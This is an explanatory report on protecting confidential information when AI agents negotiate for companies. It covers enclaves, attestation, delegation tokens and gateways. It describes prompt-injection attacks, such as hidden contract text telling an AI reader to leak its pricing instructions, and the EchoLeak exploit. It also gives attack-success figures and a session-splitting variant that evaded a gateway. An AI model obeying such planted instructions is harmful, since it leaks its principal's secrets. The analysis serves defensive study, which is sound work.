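# Secure platforms for AI agents that handle their principals' confidential information

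## The parties, their secrets and the guarantees an agent must match

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents often need confidential information to be useful. For example, a purchasing agent needs its principal's spending limit, and an agent that reviews contracts needs their text. When the agents of two principals interact, each holds information that the other side could profit from. A secure platform consists of the computers, software, rules and service providers that let agents deal with each other while each principal keeps control of its own information.

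Using agents to deal with outsiders is a new practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. In mid-2026 these firms mostly gave outward-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook. It was not yet clear what use a flexible, highly autonomous agent would have in dealings with outsiders. ARIA, a British public research funding agency, pays teams through its *Scaling Trust* programme to build open-source infrastructure with which such agents could coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims for the people they represent.

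### A licence negotiation

For example, a small drug company might want a manufacturer to produce its new medicine under licence. The company's agent holds the unpublished formula, the trial records of 400 patients and the lowest price the company would accept, £2.0 million. The manufacturer's agent holds a budget of £3.0 million. Each company is the other's counterparty, a term that includes both the agent and the people it represents.

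Any price between the two figures suits both companies, so they are bargaining over £1.0 million. If the manufacturer learns the drug company's minimum, it can offer slightly more than £2.0 million and wait. If the drug company learns the manufacturer's budget, it can hold out for nearly £3.0 million. A leak of either figure could cost its owner about £0.5 million compared with an even split at £2.5 million.

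These secrets carry different risks. A minimum price matters only until the parties sign, and each offer reveals a little about it. The formula may stay valuable for years, and a single copy is enough to expose it. Yet the manufacturer cannot judge its worth without learning something about it. The trial records concern 400 people who are not part of the negotiation. The manufacturer probably needs the trial results far more than the participants' names and medical histories.

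None of these secrets can be taken back once disclosed. Reid and colleagues list this among the risks that appear when agents work across organisations: once data has crossed the boundary, the sender depends on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute or the courts, all of which move at human speed. A disclosed formula cannot be recovered the way a mistaken payment may be, so most of the protection has to act before the agent sends anything.

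### Who could break a secret

The agent that carries this information consists of several parts in different places, usually supplied by different companies. A language model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is done. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) lists who controls what when an agent runs as a cloud service, and the list fits the licence negotiation with few changes.

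An operator is whoever runs the computers and software on which an agent or a mediator works. The cloud operator rents out the computers and controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among many customers. Through the hypervisor it can read any memory that lacks special protection, and the formula sits in that memory in readable form while the agent works on it. The model provider supplies the language model and often runs it too, in which case it receives every prompt, including the one containing the agent's £2.0 million minimum. The agent developer wrote the standing instructions and the harness. One careless line of logging code could copy patient records into a file that the developer's support staff can open.

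Tool providers run the outside services that the agent calls, such as a database of known chemical compounds. To find out whether the company's compound is new, the agent has to describe it, and the database's owner can tell from the query alone what the company is working on. *TrustedARI* (2026) adds routing services, which are easy to overlook. Examples are OpenRouter, which connects agents to models, and Zapier, which connects them to web services. These services assemble requests, forward them and handle the billing. A company may therefore reveal its formula to a router it chose only to save engineering work.

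The counterparty has the strongest motive to learn the principal's secrets and the simplest method, which is to ask the agent for them. It can also infer information from the offers it receives, or place instructions for the agent in a draft contract. An outside attacker with no role in the system needs only a web page or an email that the agent will read.

Bodea and colleagues observe that accidental misuse, a wrong setting or a break-in at one well-meaning party is enough to breach confidentiality, because the data flows through all the parties.

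### Protocols, enclaves and attestation

Two protocols carry most of this traffic in a common format. An agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call a tool and receive the answer. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) handles messages and tasks that agents pass to one another, including agents from different organisations. A shared format makes connection easy but does not determine whether the recipient should have the contents.

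In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. Suppose the manufacturer's draft contract contains a line, in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that reads the document to attach its pricing instructions to its next reply. The model receives the company's instructions and the contract as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish one from the other.

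People who distrust each other often turn to a trusted third party, such as an escrow agent, which they all rely on to follow agreed rules and keep their inputs secret. For software agents, this role could be filled by a mediator, a provider that stands between them and routes, checks or computes on what they send. But the mediator may not deserve that trust, since it may be one more company with access to the formula.

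A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change, which reduces how much others must trust the owner. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor usually encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, which protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. An enclave removes the cloud operator's software from that base but leaves the chip, its low-level firmware and the program inside the enclave, so a flaw in any of these can still expose the formula.

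The drug company still has to know that a distant enclave is real and runs the right program. Remote attestation provides evidence of this through a hardware-signed statement that identifies the software in the enclave.

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software in it, h = H(software). A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the program produces a different one.
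2. The drug company sends a nonce, n: a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The hardware signs both values together, s = Sign(h, n), with a private key that should never leave the chip, and returns the result.
4. The company checks the signature, checks that n is the number it sent, and compares h with the hash of a program that it, or someone it relies on, has examined.
5. If everything matches, the company sends the formula, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it.

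Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record a valid statement on Monday, replace the program on Tuesday and replay Monday's statement to anyone who asked. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023) explains that a matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the statement after the nonce existed, but not when it collected the values. The machine's state can also change a moment after signing. The same document separates the attester, which produces the evidence, from the verifier, which appraises it, and the relying party, which acts on the result. The drug company could be both verifier and relying party, or could hire a specialist to verify. Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge the evidence, which makes all the checks in step 4 worthless.

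A valid attestation shows the company which software is running, but not whether the agent is well designed.

### What "the same guarantees" can mean

A useful baseline is the company's head of licensing, negotiating from her own office. If an agent takes over, the company should be no more exposed than it was with her. That standard is demanding but well short of perfect security, since people sometimes discuss confidential matters on trains and employees sometimes sell secrets.

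The formula stays confidential because strangers cannot get into her files and because she judges what to say. An agent needs both protections, and a locked machine provides only the first. She can also rely on the integrity of her material, meaning that nobody rewrites her instructions or the trial results between meetings. Authenticity means that she knows whom she is talking to and the manufacturer knows that she speaks for the company. Her authority is limited, since the board must approve the final terms and she cannot sell the company's laboratory along with the licence.

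When talks fail, the two sides usually return or destroy each other's documents. An agent could in principle also forget what it learned, such as a formula, which a person cannot do on request. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a protocol agents might use to forget confidential information after an interaction, but this is a direction for research. Deleting an agent's notes is easy, but a provider may have kept the prompts in a log, and the manufacturer's agent may have passed a summary to its staff.

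The last two guarantees, accountability and legal protection, concern what happens afterwards. Accountability means that someone can reconstruct who disclosed or agreed to what, and that a person or company answers for it. Legal protection comes from the head of licensing's employment contract, duties of confidence and, in her talks with the company's lawyers, legal privilege. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so every duty has to rest on a person or firm connected with the agent.

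The manufacturer must receive the same protection for its £3.0 million figure, because a platform that protects only one side's secrets will not attract both sides.

### Why an agent does not inherit its principal's protection

An agent cannot simply take over the company's existing security. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, explains why. In an ordinary online service, programmers fix the logic in advance and keep it separate from the data. In an agent, the language model decides which tools to call and what to pass on based on whatever text is in front of it, so data can redirect the program. Checking identities does not prevent this, because the white text still reaches the model even if the manufacturer is who it claims to be and the signature on its contract is valid.

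In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Reid and colleagues report 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count does not show how many worked, and 60 of the posts were duplicates from one actor. Anyone could also edit any existing Moltbook post without logging in, so an attacker could make a text malicious after an agent's owner had checked it. This flaw may matter more for platform design than the number of attempts.

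The agent's authority has the same weakness as its instructions. Conventional software enforces permissions at fixed points, with credentials that cover particular operations. An agent's permission to bargain but not to disclose may exist only as a sentence in its prompt, and a later sentence can conflict with it. Delegation, the grant of limited authority by a principal to an agent or by one agent to another, weakens this limit further. The drug company's agent might ask a specialist agent to review the safety data, and the specialist might call a statistics tool. Each step passes on a paraphrase of what the company wanted. According to Forough and colleagues, no standard mechanism yet proves that the final action in such a chain stayed within what the principal first allowed.

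Over several weeks, the agent also builds up a memory of the formula, the board's comments, earlier offers and parts of the patient files, some in its working text and some in long-term storage that it searches when needed. The head of licensing accumulates knowledge too, but she has a fair sense of which facts belong in which conversation. Reid and colleagues list single-user model training as a risk factor, because an agent trained this way may fail to separate its organisation's private information from what it may share with a counterparty. They add that an agent does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them, and faces no real consequences for breaking them.

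All of this takes place on other people's machines, where whoever controls the layer beneath the software that filters prompts and outputs can bypass it. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares the protections agents lack with those of operating systems. When ordinary programs arrived, they already had separate memory, file permissions and controlled channels between them. Agents declare their own names, take in untrusted text without any reliable filter and act under vague permissions. According to the paper, good building blocks exist, but no mandatory layer yet checks every crossing between untrusted input, the agent's reasoning and its actions.

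### The malicious host

Computer scientists met part of this problem in the 1990s, when several groups worked on mobile agents. These were programs without a language model that travelled from computer to computer to search a database or buy something for their owner. In *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), Farmer, Guttman and Swarup saw the main complication as the agent passing through hosts that its owner trusts to different degrees, where its state can change in harmful ways. Much of the early work aimed to protect the host from the visiting agent. Protecting the agent from its host became known as the "malicious host" problem.

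*On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, 1998) considers an agent that carries the highest price its owner will pay, a case close to the licence negotiation. It notes that users have guarantees on their own computers so basic that they hardly think of them: the program runs correctly and at most once, the clock is roughly right, and the user can watch for irregularities and log them as evidence. An agent on someone else's computer has none of these guarantees. The host can take the agent's program apart, read its data or alter either.

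The host can also experiment on the agent by feeding it an offer, noting the answer, resetting it to its starting state and trying again. Suppose the drug company's agent accepts any offer at or above its minimum. If the host knows the minimum is between zero and £3.0 million and wants it to the nearest £10,000, there are about 300 possibilities. Each trial halves these, so nine trials are enough (2⁹ = 512), and the host does not need to read the agent's memory. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a modern host would need more trials, but it could run them in minutes. Enclaves alone do not remove this danger; Forough and colleagues list protection against rollback to an earlier state as needing additional mechanisms.

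Wilhelm and his co-authors identified four possible foundations for trust in a host: blind trust, reputation, control backed by punishment, and technical enforcement of a published policy. They thought reputation and punishment were useful but weak for protecting secrets, because both depend on someone discovering the breach, which is hard when a stolen copy leaves the original in place. Insiders who act for private gain make discovery harder still. They considered technical enforcement best and thought it required tamper-proof hardware. They proposed a sealed computer inside the host's computer, with a private key that even its physical owner could not learn. This design is very close to a secure enclave. The agent's owner would have to trust the device's manufacturer instead of the host.

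Sander and Tschudin reported in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998) that people generally believed mobile code could not compute privately without special hardware, and that many doubted an agent could keep even a signing key from its host. Cryptographers tried to do without such hardware by using "encrypted functions", which let a host run a program without understanding it. This approach works only if the program's owner alone learns the result. If the host is also to receive some output, Algesheimer and colleagues argued in *Cryptographic security for mobile code* (2001), the parties need at least minimal trust in a third party. This applies to a negotiation, because both companies must learn whether they have a deal and at what price.

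Designs differed in how much the third party should do. Algesheimer's group wanted an independent party that needs as little trust as possible. Ajmani, Morris and Liskov gave it a larger role in *A Trusted Third-Party Computation Service*. Their system, TEP, hosts the sensitive portion of a shared program, such as an auction, because running that portion on any one participant's computer would expose the others' inputs. Multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, avoids such a central host but is slow. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of such cryptography at a hundred to ten thousand times, which they consider impractical for interactive work with large language models. The overhead may be acceptable for a far smaller computation, such as checking whether £2.0 million is less than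 £3.0 million.

The old research on mobile agents still applies to the machine and the joint computation, but it helps much less with prompt injection, because a mobile agent of 1998 followed a fixed program. Its host could tamper with it, but a sentence in a product description could not give it new goals.

### Systems outside the agent

One response is to train agents to resist such sentences. Chan and colleagues agree that training is valuable but argue that it is not enough, partly because it has proved hard to make agents robust against deliberate attack, and partly because no developer controls the many different agents that its own agent will meet. They compare this to road safety, where training improves individual drivers but safe roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols, outside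 the agents, that shape how agents deal with one another and with the rest of the world.

They give this infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to particular agents and the people behind them, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. Attribution includes identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for instance in a legal dispute. The drug company might value that privacy, since even the news that it is looking for a manufacturer could interest competitors.

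The proposal's remedies are its weakest part when it comes to confidential information. The paper recommends rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A rollback can cancel an order or restore a file, but it cannot make the manufacturer forget a formula. The paper also raises the problem of adoption. An identity system or message protocol helps only if the other side recognises it, whereas a layer through which a company oversees its own agent is useful from the first day. Each new piece of infrastructure may also become another place where secrets accumulate. For example, a mediator that checks every message for leaks has to read every message, unless it works inside an enclave or on encrypted data.

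The licence negotiation has an advantage over dealings on the open internet because the two companies know each other and can agree on shared rules before their agents exchange anything. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance. Each company controls its own agent but cannot look inside the other's, so the shared rules have to compensate for that lack of visibility.

### Assigning the guarantees

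The table below matches each guarantee to a part of the platform. Confidentiality has two rows because the measures that stop the cloud operator from reading the agent's memory do not restrict what the agent writes to the manufacturer. The table also uses the term information-flow control, which means labelling data by who may receive it and enforcing those labels on everything derived from it, so that a summary of the patient records remains as restricted as the records.

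| Guarantee | What it requires in the negotiation | Who could break it | What must uphold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality where the agent runs | No outsider reads the formula, the £2.0 million minimum or the patient records in memory, storage or prompts | Cloud operator, model provider, agent developer, routing service | Secure enclaves for agent and model, remote attestation, encrypted storage |
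| Confidentiality in what the agent sends | Each recipient gets only what the company has approved for it | Counterparty, tool provider, outside attacker using prompt injection, the agent through poor judgement | Information-flow control, checks on outgoing messages, a neutral mediator or multi-party computation for joint results |
| Integrity | Nobody alters the agent's program, its instructions, the trial results or an offer | Cloud operator, agent developer, tool provider, outside attacker | Attested software, signed messages, separation of untrusted text from instructions |
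| Authenticity | Each agent knows which company the other represents and whether an offer is current | Impostor, routing service that replays old messages | Identity binding, signatures, nonces |
| Limited authority | The agent cannot accept less than £2.0 million or release the formula without approval | Counterparty, outside attacker, a second agent that exceeds its task | Permissions enforced outside the model, narrow credentials, human approval of irreversible steps |
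| Deletion | If talks fail, no copy of the formula survives outside the company | Counterparty, model provider, tool provider, mediator | Short-lived enclaves and keys, retention limits, audits |
| Accountability | A record shows which agent disclosed or agreed to what, and for whom | Anyone who can edit the record, a counterparty that disowns its agent | Tamper-evident logs, identity binding |
| Legal protection | Providers and counterparty owe enforceable duties of confidence | A provider whose terms exclude such duties, an authority that can compel disclosure | Contracts, choice of provider and of jurisdiction |

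The rows depend on different kinds of trust. For the first five, the platform can enforce much of the rule technically, which makes a breach difficult. It can enforce deletion only in part. The company can destroy the keys to its own enclave, but once the manufacturer's staff have read a document, only the contract and their employer's reputation support the promise to destroy it. Legal protection relies on control and punishment from the start, and Wilhelm and his co-authors recognized in 1998 that this approach is weak because somebody has to notice the breach first.

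A list made for one example may have gaps. An independent check is the set of nine security goals that Forough and colleagues use to compare hardware-based defences for agents.

| Security goal | Its meaning in the negotiation | Guarantee it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | The formula and records stay secret before and while the model reads them | Confidentiality where the agent runs |
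| Model confidentiality | The model's weights stay secret, and so do the standing instructions with the £2.0 million minimum | Confidentiality where the agent runs |
| Memory confidentiality | Stored notes, past offers and working state stay secret | Confidentiality where the agent runs |
| Execution integrity | The program that runs is the one the company examined | Integrity |
| Tool-call integrity | A database query leaves unaltered, and only if policy permits it | Integrity, limited authority |
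| Message authenticity | An offer of £2.4 million really comes from the manufacturer's agent | Authenticity |
| Provenance | The company can trace which document, tool or agent lay behind a figure | Accountability |
| Freshness | Last week's offer or attestation cannot pass for today's | Authenticity |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing and patterns of memory use do not betray what the agent is processing | Confidentiality where the agent runs |

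The comparison shows that side channels belong among the threats in the first row of the first table. The likely attacker is another customer on the same physical machine, a party missing from that row, who can measure delays without any access to the agent's data. Model confidentiality matters because providers have secrets too. The model provider will not place its weights on a platform where the drug company or the cloud operator could copy them.

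Forough and colleagues reviewed seven existing systems against the nine goals and found that none directly covered freshness or side-channel resistance. The broadest system, Omega, which Bodea and colleagues built, directly covered five goals and partly covered the other four. The reviewers counted a goal as covered only if a system had a specific mechanism for it, so they may have understated coverage. They considered only defences based on secure hardware.

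The nine goals also omit deletion, legal protection and availability, all of which the drug company needs. A cloud operator could, for example, refuse to run the enclave on the day an offer expires. The largest omission is the second row of the first table. If the manufacturer's agent simply asks for the lowest acceptable price and the company's agent answers £2.0 million, the hardware has worked correctly and all nine goals may still hold. Their authors intended this narrow scope and state that secure hardware cannot stop an agent from leaking data through its own outputs.

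Tool-call integrity provides only part of the guarantee of limited authority. It ensures that an action leaves the agent "only under the intended policy", but this assumes that the company has written such a policy in a form software can enforce and that the platform can identify whose agent is making the request.

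## Giving the agent an identity and limited authority

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's login. Suppose the head of licensing gives her password to the negotiating agent. The agent can open the documents for this deal, but also her email, the personnel files she can see and every other project she works on. The company's data room, where deal documents are kept online, records her name beside every download, so nobody can tell later whether she or the agent copied the formula. To stop the agent, she has to change the password, which also locks out any other program that uses it.

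Ordinary web applications avoid this with OAuth 2.0, a protocol through which a user lets one service reach her data in another without handing over a password. The application receives an access token, which it presents with each request and which covers only certain operations. OpenID Connect, an extension, adds a signed statement of who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. An agent could use the same protocols, but they make assumptions about human users that don't hold for agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged lose the accountability that made it useful, because they end up either replaying the user's own token or issuing fixed keys with broad rights.

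### Three ways to act for someone

An agent that impersonates its user presents the user's credentials, so the service cannot tell which of them is making a request. An agent that acts on the user's behalf has its own identity, and each request names both the agent and the user. An agent can also have a standalone account that belongs only to it, with rights that an administrator sets, much as for a new employee.

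| | Impersonation | On behalf of the user | Standalone account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the data room's record | Head of licensing | The agent, acting for the head of licensing | The agent |
| What the agent can reach | Everything she can | The part of her access that she granted | Whatever the administrator allowed |
| How the company stops it | Change her password or end her sessions | Revoke one grant | Disable the account |
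| Main weakness | Too much power and no trace of the agent | Every service must support it | No record of who wanted a particular action |

*AI Identity* describes a model called the Triangle of Trust, which requires trust to be established separately between user and agent, agent and service, and user and service. Impersonation establishes only the last of these. A standalone account suits work that no particular person requests, such as a nightly search for new patents. The licence negotiation needs the arrangement in the middle column, because the manufacturer will want to know on whose authority the agent makes an offer.

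A vault can hold the credential and give the agent an opaque reference to use in its place. A prompt injection then cannot make the agent reveal the credential, because the agent never had it, but an attacker may still persuade the agent to use the reference.

### From grant to revocation

South and colleagues use three signed tokens to give an agent access on a user's behalf. The user's ID token is the one people already use to log in. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can also list its capabilities and limits. The third, which is new, is a delegation token that the user signs. It contains hashes of the other two, so nobody can attach the user's permission to a different agent. The following example shows how one delegation might work when these are combined with ordinary short-lived OAuth tokens.

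1. The head of licensing logs in to the company's OpenID provider, the service that authenticates its users, and registers the negotiating agent there.
2. She signs a delegation token. It allows the agent to read the trial summary and the patent filings and to exchange offers with the manufacturer until 30 June.
3. The agent presents this grant to the company's authorisation server and receives an access token that works for ten minutes, in the data room only.
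4. The data room checks the signatures and the expiry time, confirms that the token belongs to this agent, and compares the requested file with the grant. It opens the trial summary and refuses the patient records.
5. The talks fail on 12 June and she revokes the grant. The authorisation server issues no more tokens.

After revocation, the agent's last token keeps working for up to ten minutes if the data room verifies tokens without contacting the provider. If the data room checks each request with the provider, access ends at once, but requests take longer and the provider gets a log of everything the agent opens. Either way, revocation does not remove what the agent has already read.

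South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token could also summarise the agent's goal and limits, so that outside services can guide it. This would help an agent that books flights, but it could do serious harm in a negotiation. A token containing the words "may accept £2.0 million or more" would reveal the company's minimum to the manufacturer in the first message. The company therefore needs a credential to show the manufacturer that proves the agent's authority to negotiate, and a separate price rule that the company's own systems enforce and never send.

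Somebody also has to turn an instruction like "get us a good licence deal" into rules that software can apply. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which lists the files, tools and services an agent may use, from task scoping, which lists the jobs it may do. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation because resources are easy to list and ordinary software can enforce the list, even if an attacker has tricked the model. Plain language is too vague to use alone because two readers may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They propose that the user describe the limits in ordinary words, a language model draft the formal policy, and the user correct and approve it. They leave open how reliably models can translate those limits into policy, so the user's review matters. The system can ask the user again before rare or risky actions, but people who get too many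 requests start approving them unread.

Resource limits protect the patient records well, because an agent cannot leak a file it never opened. They protect the minimum price much less, because the agent needs to know it to bargain.

### When one agent hires another

Suppose the negotiator hires a document-search agent to find earlier patents on similar compounds. The search agent has its own rights, which it uses for many customers. Its authority on this job should be the intersection of all the grants along the chain, so it may do only things that the head of licensing allowed the negotiator to do and that its own role also permits.

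Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives this rule an exact form. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

| | Negotiator's grant | Search agent's own role | Effective authority |
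|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Trial summary, patent filings, formula file | Trial summary, patent filings, public chemistry database | Trial summary, patent filings |
| Actions | Search, read document, open formula, message manufacturer | Search, read document, query outside database | Search, read document |
| Data classes | Public, confidential, secret | Public, confidential | Public, confidential |
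| Forbidden combinations | Open formula with message manufacturer | Read document with query outside database | Both |

The search agent normally queries the public chemistry database, but it cannot here because the negotiator never had that right to pass on. This protects the company, since a query could reveal the compound. If the search agent needs the database, the head of licensing has to widen the original grant.

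Muruaga adds budgets, including a limit on irreversible actions per session and a ceiling on total potential damage. Each resource gets a damage score between 0 and 1. Suppose the ceiling is 0.6 and the negotiator has already used 0.3. The search agent inherits that 0.3, so it can't access a file with a score of 0.4 even if the file is on its list. Software outside the agents has to track these budgets and compute each intersection, because a hijacked agent would report a wider scope.

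The paper proves that, under these rules, the damage an attacker can do never grows from one agent to the next. It can stay the same, because if every grant in the chain is equally broad, their intersection is just as broad. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) arrive at much the same rule in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* and extend it to human approval, so that an action that needs approval for one agent still needs it for agents further down the chain. In their evaluation, their system intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events and completed 86.9% of tasks.

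### What the standards support

Existing standards support a single delegation much better than a chain of them. OAuth's Token Exchange extension can record which party acted for which, in nested entries, but Muruaga points out that recording a chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace the authority back to the original person. It described AIMS, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, as still at an early stage.

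The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, surveyed the field in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The survey cites IETF drafts, which can change or lapse, on agents that act on behalf of users and on carrying identity from one domain to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes common fields for an agent's identity, its delegation chain and the attestation of its software. It is one author's proposal, although its title describes it as a standard extension. A company that builds a platform now can use ordinary OAuth for the first grant but will probably have to enforce the intersection in its own gateway.

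The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the principle of "zero trust" for enterprise networks in 2020. It requires checking every request where it arrives, wherever it comes from. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies this principle to agents from different organisations.

### Recognising another company's agent

In ATI, each company runs its own certificate authority, which signs certificates that link an agent's public key to the company and to a role. The drug company and the manufacturer exchange their authorities' public keys and need no common authority above them. An agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so an impostor cannot simply pick another agent's identifier.

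When the manufacturer's agent asks for the trial summary, it signs the request and attaches its certificate. A checkpoint at the drug company, which runs outside any language model, verifies the signature. It then checks that the manufacturer's authority issued the certificate, that the certificate is in date, and that the drug company has not revoked the agent or its employer. Each authority can issue certificates only for its own company's agents, so an intruder who breaks into a third partner's systems cannot create a false agent of the manufacturer. The checkpoint also compares the agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions. It then applies rules at each tool call, such as one that lets outsiders read certain records but never change them.

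Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack within and between two of them. They used five wordings, five models and three repetitions, for 75 trials per attack. They added the checks one group at a time.

| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped after it |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger without a key | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 56% | 100% |
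| Secretly substituted model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Replay of a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 16% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | No check targets it | 52% with all checks on |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though some of the underlying values were inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The five models were small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. The results in the rows at 100% should apply better to current models, because in those cases the code blocks the attack before the agent's model runs.

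The simulation ran in one process on one computer, so it tested whether the checks catch a substituted model but not whether one company can verify what runs on another's machines. To verify this, ATI relies on reports from the other company's host, which a dishonest host can falsify. Hardware-based attestation would be stronger. The tests also left out delegation tokens because a single checkpoint could see every step. Each organisation keeps its own revocation list, and the researchers did not measure how quickly news of a stolen key would reach the others.

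In a negotiation, checking the standing instructions by hash can also reveal a confidential price. If the instructions contain the £2.0 million minimum and the manufacturer can guess the rest of the wording, it can hash a version for each of about 300 plausible prices and see which hash matches. Adding a long random string to the instructions, or keeping the price out of them, prevents this.

### The confused deputy

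Prompt injection remained about as successful with every check switched on because the agent carrying it out is genuine. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has valid rights and someone who lacks them tricks it into misusing them.

The negotiator can open the drug company's pricing memo, but the manufacturer's agent cannot. The negotiator also reads the manufacturer's draft contract, which now contains hidden instructions to send the memo. The data room follows its rules when it releases the memo, because the right agent presented a valid token. The mail gateway also follows its rules when it delivers the negotiator's message, because the negotiator is allowed to write to the manufacturer.

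Muruaga proposes checking each action against what the agent has already done in the session. If the policy forbids opening the formula and messaging the manufacturer in the same session, the gateway refuses whichever comes second, however persuasive the contract was. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, to catch an agent that first copies the secret into a harmless-looking file. Muruaga proves that this works if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the gateway handles actions one at a time.

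Muruaga tested the gateway by assuming that the attack on the model had already succeeded, so the results did not depend on the model's judgement. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the test harness inserted the attacker's chosen action after the agent's first legitimate one. The gateway reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from 75% to 100%, depending on the task and channel, to zero. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as creating a false calendar entry, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

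On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the list. Attacks that need only one permitted action still worked in 60.4% of the 510 cases, because there was no combination to forbid. The gateway also reduced completion of legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. In a matched comparison, the existing tool Progent, with hand-written policies, also blocked every attack and completed slightly more tasks, so the distinctive part of *Bounded Agents* is its treatment of chains.

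This method is hard to apply to a negotiating agent, whose job is to read confidential material and then write to an outsider, because the gateway is designed to detect that pattern. The company has to define finer types of action, so that opening the formula counts differently from reading the negotiating brief. Muruaga's gateway also does not keep its history after a session ends. Of 24 attack variants designed to defeat it, the one that succeeded split the reading and the sending between two sessions. Licence talks last for weeks, so the company would need a history that covers the whole deal.

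### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on the company's incident report. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the wallet-signing service, and drained five wallets of one currency within four minutes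 before moving on to others.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and he says "none of it required a model". The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) gives AI a larger role, since the first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool. But the malware came in a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary installer that programmers use, and many other lures would have worked as well.

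The sequence of events supports Segal's view of the final step, which depended on stolen credentials and a signing service that accepted them. But the AI tool still helped the intruders get from one engineer's computer to two others. If it had valid rights on those machines that the intruders lacked, it was a confused deputy, and a tool limited to the requesting engineer's own authority could not have taken them there. The signing service also needed its own limit. *Bounded Agents* requires a single-use approval for each high-impact action, tied to the exact action and its parameters, so stolen login credentials alone would not be enough.

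Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). It had also reset credentials in June, which blocked the stolen login, but the attackers still knew whom to approach next.

### Credentials that reveal too much

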